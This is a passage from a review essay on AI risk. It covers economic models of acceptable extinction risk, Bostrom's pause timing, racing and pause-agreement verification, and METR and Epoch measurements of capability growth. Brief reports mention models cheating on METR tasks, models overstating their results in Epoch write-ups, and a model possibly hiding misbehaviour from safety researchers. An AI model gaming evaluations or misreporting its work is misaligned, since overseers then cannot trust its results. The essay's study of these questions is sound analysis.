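where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI costs δ × v in expected lost life and brings g in extra consumption, so it is worth having while v is below g/δ. Jones, an economist at Stanford, values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, which makes v about 6.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but when γ is 2, wellbeing approaches an upper limit, however much consumption grows.

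Suppose that g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, so society should stop when v reaches 10. If γ is 1, v rises with the natural logarithm of consumption, so to take v from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 67 per cent, so society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and v has reached 10.

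| γ | Growth in consumption before stopping (δ = 1%) | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction | If δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | Never start |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% | Never start |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% | Never start |

When δ is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so AI isn't worth the risk at any of these values of γ. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up", and a result that drops from 40 years to none when δ doubles can't guide policy. But the table shows that two people could agree about everything AI will do and still disagree about whether to build it.

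### What longer lives add

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when AI is launched. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. If humanity survives the launch, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year. If γ is 2, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 per cent. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the limit would rise only to 7.1 per cent, because wellbeing has a ceiling.

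If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the way that extra consumption does. Almost all of the increase comes from medicine. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2 per cent, the same formula would give a limit of about 26 per cent. Accelerationists who stress cures over wealth are therefore using the stronger argument.

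However, the model assumes that the death rate would never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine achieved half the reduction that the model attributes to AI, the limit would fall from 29 to about 18 per cent. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which extends the model, similarly accounts for economic growth that would happen without AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

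Giving more weight to later generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight increases. If AI does lengthen lives and also brings infinite consumption, Jones finds that the acceptable risk can exceed 90 per cent. Much of that comes from holding the birth rate fixed, which means that longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. In his simpler example, with a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50 per cent.

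The same way of valuing lives also supports spending heavily on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

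### Bostrom's case for speed and a short pause

Nick Bostrom did much to persuade people that extinction would be especially bad because it would prevent so many future lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he sets those lives aside and asks what would be best for people alive now. He compares them to a patient with a fatal heart condition considering a risky operation.

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would lengthen the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. That holds for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit on x would be 33 per cent.

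Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. Let m<sub>0</sub> be today's death rate (1/40), m<sub>1</sub> the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. His solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

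At that point, another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than ordinary deaths would cost.

| Yearly cut in risk from research | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

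People have little reason to wait if safety research is slow, and they don't need to wait long if it is fast, so the longest delays mostly fall in between. Launching after a short delay can still be dangerous. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, a launch at the best time still has a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

That result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the threshold would fall from 19 to 6 per cent. Starting from a 20 per cent risk, the best delay would then be nearly 11 years instead of 8 months. Discounting future years can also make it better to wait. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, someone who faces a 50 per cent risk and expects research to cut it by 1 per cent a year should wait 29 years. The same person should launch immediately if life after the launch would be twice as good.

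Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a sufficiently capable system but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their work. He assumes they would reduce the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for the following year, and much more slowly after that. In one scenario, such a system is five years away, the risk starts at 20 per cent, and research reduces it by 5 per cent a year until the system exists. The best pause is then about nine months. He also thinks that if society can choose how quickly to reach that stage, it should often hurry.

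He doesn't recommend any particular government policy, and he lists fourteen ways in which a pause could backfire. For example, chips might keep improving during a pause and cause a dangerous jump when it ends, or a temporary ban might become permanent. The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch than the young and comfortable, who can wait longer.

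### The people the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the calculation excludes people's concern for future generations, including his own concern. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom responded to similar criticism by saying that he doesn't endorse this perspective all things considered, but thinks it could be one component of a sensible view. Commenters also argued that people now alive want humanity to continue, so the model misdescribes even their interests. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future ones. That is true, but a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

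The omission changes the answer a lot. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) takes humanity's survival as the aim, so the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys civilisation first, rather than the ordinary deaths in the meantime. Suppose that chance is one in a thousand each year and research cuts the risk from AI by 10 per cent a year. Humanity should then wait until the risk from AI is about 0.9 per cent, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20 per cent. If the yearly chance of some other catastrophe is one in a hundred, the wait is about eight years. Bostrom's formula gave eight months for the same AI risk and pace of research.

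Even this approach doesn't require waiting for perfect safety. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger risks.

### Whether racing leaves less time for safety

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing makes AI more dangerous even for the winner. If a country doubles its speed of development, researchers have half as long to study and use the AI systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them, so they will have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level. For instance, if research cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year, a ten-year path leaves 35 per cent of the original risk and a five-year path leaves 59 per cent.

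The opposing view is that safety research advances mainly when more capable systems become available, because researchers can learn things from them that they can't learn from weaker ones, and the systems can do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing down might barely reduce the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that addressing many dangers, including misuse and war, also requires laws and international agreements, which governments can't speed up in the same way.

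That reply is persuasive about institutions, but for technical research it matters where the extra speed comes from. A company that works twice as fast because it has twice the computing power could do the same amount of safety work in half the time, except for experiments that can't be sped up. A company that speeds up by shifting people from safety to capabilities would do much less safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum plausibly expect competition to produce the second result, but their argument depends on it.

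They also point out that much safety research consists of tests that show developers when to stop, and a developer who can't risk stopping gains little from them. This is a problem for Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later, because a country that hurried to stay ahead of a close rival will probably still have that rival close behind when it is time to pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 units if neither races, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They reject that conclusion, arguing that the extra dangers of a mutual race reduce its payoff from 2 units to 1. Racing would still be the better choice with that change alone, because 1 is more than 0, so they also argue that the winner may gain less than supporters of racing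 expect, and that countries can use deterrence or agreements to influence whether their rivals race.

### How long an agreement could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two countries stop developing more capable AI for 36 months but continue their safety research. One country is six months behind, and 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly continued, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less left to copy.

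Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later can therefore move faster. The time needed to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, even though the visible gap in capability hasn't changed.

In the main example, each country gets 2.5 units if both comply, 1 if they race openly and 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of f times a month, and the other country has w months to respond. They catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − e<sup>−fw</sup>, so cheating doesn't pay if

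f ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] / w = 0.383 / w

Inspection reduces each country's payoff by 27 × f. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 units it gains by cooperating, so f can be at most 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months, and the time needed to catch up falls below that in month 18.9. From then on, enough inspection to deter cheating would take more from each country than it gains by cooperating.

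Halving the cost of inspection would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research, and inspectors could verify it, cooperation would be worth more and could last until month 25.5. Closer rivals would find it harder to agree, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the original cost of inspection.

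These dates require governments to tolerate a lot of undetected cheating. At the minimum level of inspection, a cheat has only a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time. Raising that to 90 per cent would take six times as much inspection, which neither country would pay for. Gan also counts the leader as having lost if the follower overtakes it during the pause, but in his simulation a leader that waits the full 36 months still reaches the most advanced level first.

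The benefit of pausing is uncertain too. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent when both countries race. A 24-month pause reduces it to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI, but only to 79 per cent if it can't. A more reliable finding is that countries that pause while adding chips have less and less time to respond to cheating. In this model, an agreement that also froze computing power would keep that time from shrinking.

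### Which inputs anyone can measure

Some of these inputs are fairly easy to measure. Statisticians know the death rate, and analysts can estimate computing power from chip sales and data centres. Gan's date depends most on the growth of computing power and the cost of inspection. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the last month for cooperation would move from 18.9 to 10.9. Governments could learn the cost of inspection by inspecting a few data centres. Test scores roughly show how far one country is behind another, but Gan had to infer how much of the follower's progress came from the leader.

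Economists can estimate γ and the value of a year of life from what people pay to avoid small risks and from how they save and insure themselves. But nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold rise in consumption, or a risk that everyone dies at once. Raising γ from 1 to 2 reduces the acceptable risk in Jones's example from 33 to 4 per cent.

The best delay in Bostrom's model can change from months to a decade depending on how much superintelligence would lengthen lives, which nobody can yet measure. Medical trials can show whether today's AI helps to find drugs, but not whether a future system could stop ageing. The probability of extinction is no easier to measure, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave.

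All of the timing models also need a rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom tries values from zero to 99 per cent a year, and Gan's calibration implies about 64 per cent. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they don't know how much less likely a catastrophe is when it misbehaves less often. Better measurements might narrow the range of plausible rates, but they could not settle how much weight to give future generations.

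## Measurements of how fast capabilities are rising

Capability growth is easier to measure than most of the inputs to those models, and testers have tracked it closely since 2023. They give AI systems exams, estimate the length of the tasks a system can finish, and check whether AI helps companies build better AI. All the results show capabilities rising, but people disagree about how much the gains matter outside tests.

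### Exam scores

Some of the steepest rises have been in mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

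Humanity's Last Exam is a test made up of expert questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues introduced it in a paper of the same name in early 2025 and reported a best score of 8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the newer model could use tools and the models in the 2025 paper could not.

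Models can now answer questions they got wrong a year or two ago, but exam scores are a poor guide to the speed of progress. If all the problems in a test are about equally hard, a small improvement could take a model from almost no marks to almost full marks, while a much larger improvement before or after that would hardly change its score. AI has no scale on which each extra point stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that anyone who says AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" needs such a scale.

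Another problem is that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to tell them apart. The hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated after fourteen months.

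### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI capabilities in human working time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. The resulting chart became widely known as "the METR graph". According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, one Google DeepMind engineer described it as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

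METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explain how testers arrive at the figure:

1. They assemble self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check.
2. They pay skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest they estimate the time.
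3. They run a model six times on each task and look for runs in which it cheated.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For the best public models of February and March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent and about 1.5 hours at 80 per cent, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports. If one curve passes through both points, b is 2/3. The same curve predicts 90 per cent success on tasks of about 27 minutes and 99 per cent on tasks of about 44 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more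 very short tasks to measure one accurately.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't mean that a model can replace a professional for 12 hours. The people METR times come to each task without background, like a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who knew the project would often need much less time. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

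The table gives the horizons of several leading models. The figures for 2025 up to GPT-5 are METR's, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025). The figures for the two Claude Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | When METR added it to its chart | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
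| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | May 2026 | Too long to measure reliably |

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days. It doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025 up to August. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best model's horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 had already reached half that, and she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering seemed much too conservative.

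The latest estimates are the least certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those. METR therefore warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model had not solved the task legitimately. Even the lower bound of 5.3 hours is more than double GPT-5's figure from six months earlier, so the horizon is growing, though how fast is uncertain.

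METR assumes that the difficulty of tasks for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to do them, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes counts as much as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed the results of 26 models. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so models crossed that range more easily than METR's curve implies. Above 30 minutes, METR's assumption holds fairly well. The correction therefore matters more for the early part of the trend than for 2025 and 2026.

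METR published a larger set of tests in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some without a clear right answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that progress is also becoming harder to measure. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Developers can train models on such tasks by trial and error because a program can score each attempt immediately and reliably. Models have improved less at work that can't be scored this way, such as choosing a good research question.

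### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI's ability to do research matters more to the dispute than its ability to pass exams, because recursive self-improvement depends on research ability. The best evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic up to late October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

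METR's estimate uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on it and then began to gain about 29, according to a chart from METR's report in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. The new rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

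Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Lewis's objection about scales also applies here, since nobody knows whether 29 points near the top of the index are twice as much progress as 15 points lower down.

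Readers also disputed the shape of the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models make it hard to explain the trend as one big jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress, but accepts that the public models alone could support that explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the data quite well, which would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

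There are also signs of acceleration outside the Anthropic data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared different curves by how well each predicted results that Epoch had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

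METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times its old rate, so AI's share of that 0.9 increase would alone have raised progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. If the same guess is applied to the 1.4 times that METR found across all developers, the result is only about 1.3. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the change, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so the public can't check much of this. METR's assessment is still more credible than a company's own estimate, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed the redactions.

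AI could produce this 1.7-fold speed-up without having any good ideas of its own. Suppose research is a fixed list of jobs and AI does some of them instantly. Removing 41 per cent of the human work would make research 1/(1 − 0.41), or about 1.7, times as fast. By the same arithmetic, if people must still do a fifth of the work, research can never go more than five times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. A much larger acceleration would require AI to take over the parts that people still do, such as deciding what to try and judging whether it worked.

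AI has done poorly on several tests of that remaining work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI gave models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method, and neither fully solved the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both of the agents' results.

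METR reported similar results in its November update. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its employees didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below" it. Epoch's test also set a high standard, since few human researchers could invent a leading training method on request. These tests are good evidence that people still do essential work in AI research, but they are little help in predicting how long that will last.

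A pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared how quickly people worked with newer and older AI models on a well-defined research task. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot does not show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

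### Reliability and everyday work

The hardest exams measure what a model can do at its best, but employers also care how often it gets easy things wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had previously answered incorrectly. The best five of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when required to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the errors came from misreading images.

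Small, random errors would be expected to produce a drop of that size. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of success on each try gets five in a row right 86 per cent of the time, but a hundred in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. Errors matter less in real jobs, because models and people can catch and correct them along the way, but this requires somebody to check the work.

Tests based on real office work also give mixed results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The two models in the title lead Epoch's general index of capabilities.

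OpenAI and Google have since published figures on how well their models do internal company tasks. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures imply about 12 and 9 minutes.

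The contrast is real, but it partly reflects how the horizons were measured. The 26.7-hour figure is an estimate converted from a different index, not a METR measurement. An 80 per cent horizon also depends heavily on failures unrelated to a task's length. If more than a fifth of employees' requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out, no model can reach 80 per cent on tasks of any length. Naam's critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks, and have suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. The companies' data are still useful despite these objections, because vague requests are part of most jobs and benchmarks leave them out.

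The best-known evidence against AI's usefulness, now mostly of historical interest, is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed that it had reduced it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

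METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, although both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and so some stayed out of the trial or held back the tasks on which AI would have helped them most.

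The first trial still gives reason to be cautious about surveys, because the programmers were wrong about even the direction of the effect. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, since people may use AI to do extra tasks quickly that would not otherwise have been worth doing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track more objective evidence, such as how researchers spend their time and how the companies divide spending between people and computing power.

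### Claims that AI had hit a wall

People have said several times that rapid progress was ending. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. In November 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement than the company had hoped. Altman replied that there was no wall, and in December OpenAI announced o3, which beat human experts on graduate-level science questions in the experts' own fields.

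The November 2024 reports of a wall may well have been accurate about the method they described, training ever larger models on more text. But OpenAI made its next big gains by training models to reason, and the industry kept progressing. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch attributed the acceleration that followed to reasoning models.

Most people can't easily notice or check such gains. *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever* pointed out that most people don't do graduate-level science, so they won't notice when a model gets better at it. As evidence that AI was already speeding up science, the article cited a paper by an MIT student, which claimed that materials scientists discovered 44 per cent more materials with AI help. MIT disowned that paper in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data.

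People repeated the claim more forcefully when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users had expected an improvement as large as the one GPT-4 had brought, and were disappointed. David Sacks wrote on X that the doomers had been wrong. He said they had predicted that one leading model would improve itself and leave all the others behind, but the top models were performing at similar levels and companies kept overtaking one another. He thought this might be the best-case scenario for AI.

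GPT-5 disappointed only people who had expected a very large jump. Its time horizon was about 50 per cent longer than o3's, and Greenblatt judged that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate. GPT-5's results cast more doubt on the fastest forecasts. A commenter on tdo's thread pointed out that one prominent scenario had models reaching a time horizon of 4 hours at 80 per cent success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 reached 25 minutes. The commenter doubted that any model would improve on this eightfold that year, and none did. Early in 2026, the best figure Chan and colleagues could cite was 1 hour 10 minutes.

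Sacks's observation about competition has held up fairly well, since models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were at the top of Epoch's index in November 2026. In August 2025 he also took the absence of a runaway leader as evidence against the idea that AI would accelerate its own development. That conclusion has not held up, because a little over a year later METR estimated that AI was doing so at Anthropic. Several companies can accelerate at once, so close competition doesn't rule out the rapid takeoff that safety advocates fear.

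### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two works from April 2025 have come to represent opposite expectations of how fast AI will change the world. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is a scenario in which a fictional company fully automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one of its two endings the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other people slow development in time to keep control. *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades.

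Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between developing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so that prediction doesn't depend on slow growth in capability. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt new tools slowly. Even a model that saturated every benchmark next year would not refute their argument.

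*AI 2027* is easier to test because it contains dated numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the takeoff they had placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Many critics had expected the predictions to be much further off.

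Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had also cut the time horizon he thought it would require, at 80 per cent success, from three years to one working year, or about 2,000 hours. METR thought companies' best internal models probably had horizons of 3 to 4 hours. Getting from there to 2,000 hours takes about nine doublings, or three years at the four-month doubling time he used, so the doublings would have to speed up to get there by mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that people strongly disagree about whether to expect this speed-up, and that automated coding may not correspond to any particular horizon.

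Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they write that if AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast, its contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. They now think it likely that by the end of 2027 a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. The update relies on METR's guess about the role of AI. It also assumes that a speed-up in well-specified tasks carries over to research judgement, where models did worst in the tests described above.

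In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Narayanan, Kapoor and others published a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a very strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also predicted that most existing benchmarks would soon saturate and that AI might continue to fail at some mundane tasks, and both predictions look accurate a year later.

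They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that AI therefore should not control critical systems. They agreed too that governments should be able to follow what happens inside AI companies and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. Their main remaining factual disagreement was whether very strong AGI was likely to come soon. Kapoor hasn't treated METR's recent findings as a defeat. He welcomed its tests of open-ended work and told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

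The measurements have settled one part of the wider dispute by showing that capabilities are rising fast. Even in the data Naam relies on, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew between June and October 2026, though much more slowly than the forecasts implied. An argument against early action that assumes AI has stopped improving contradicts the results of nearly every test so far.

How soon this will change the world depends on how quickly people adopt AI, and most of the evidence on that comes from software development, which is an unusual industry. According to figures Chan and colleagues collected, 47 per cent of software developers used AI tools daily in 2025, and AI generated half of the new code at Google by early 2026. But programmers can test code easily and usually undo a mistake, and many of them work for companies that sell AI, so their rapid adoption is weak evidence of how quickly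 courts or power stations will adopt it.

Capability scores don't measure danger. General improvements can produce a hazardous skill, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but a more capable model may also be easier to supervise or better at defence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

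Much depends on whether safety research speeds up as well. Chan and colleagues think it may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research, because its results are harder to measure and a model might hide its misbehaviour. METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

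## Surveys and text analysis: what each side believes

The dispute is more about what AI will do later, and how dangerous that will be, than about what it can do today, so rising test scores haven't ended it. Pollsters have asked researchers, company staff and the public what they expect. Three organisational scholars have also used language models to break down arguments made on a popular podcast and find where they diverge.

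### How AI researchers rate the risk of extinction

AI Impacts conducts the longest-running survey of AI researchers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, whose respondents had all published at leading AI venues. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI.

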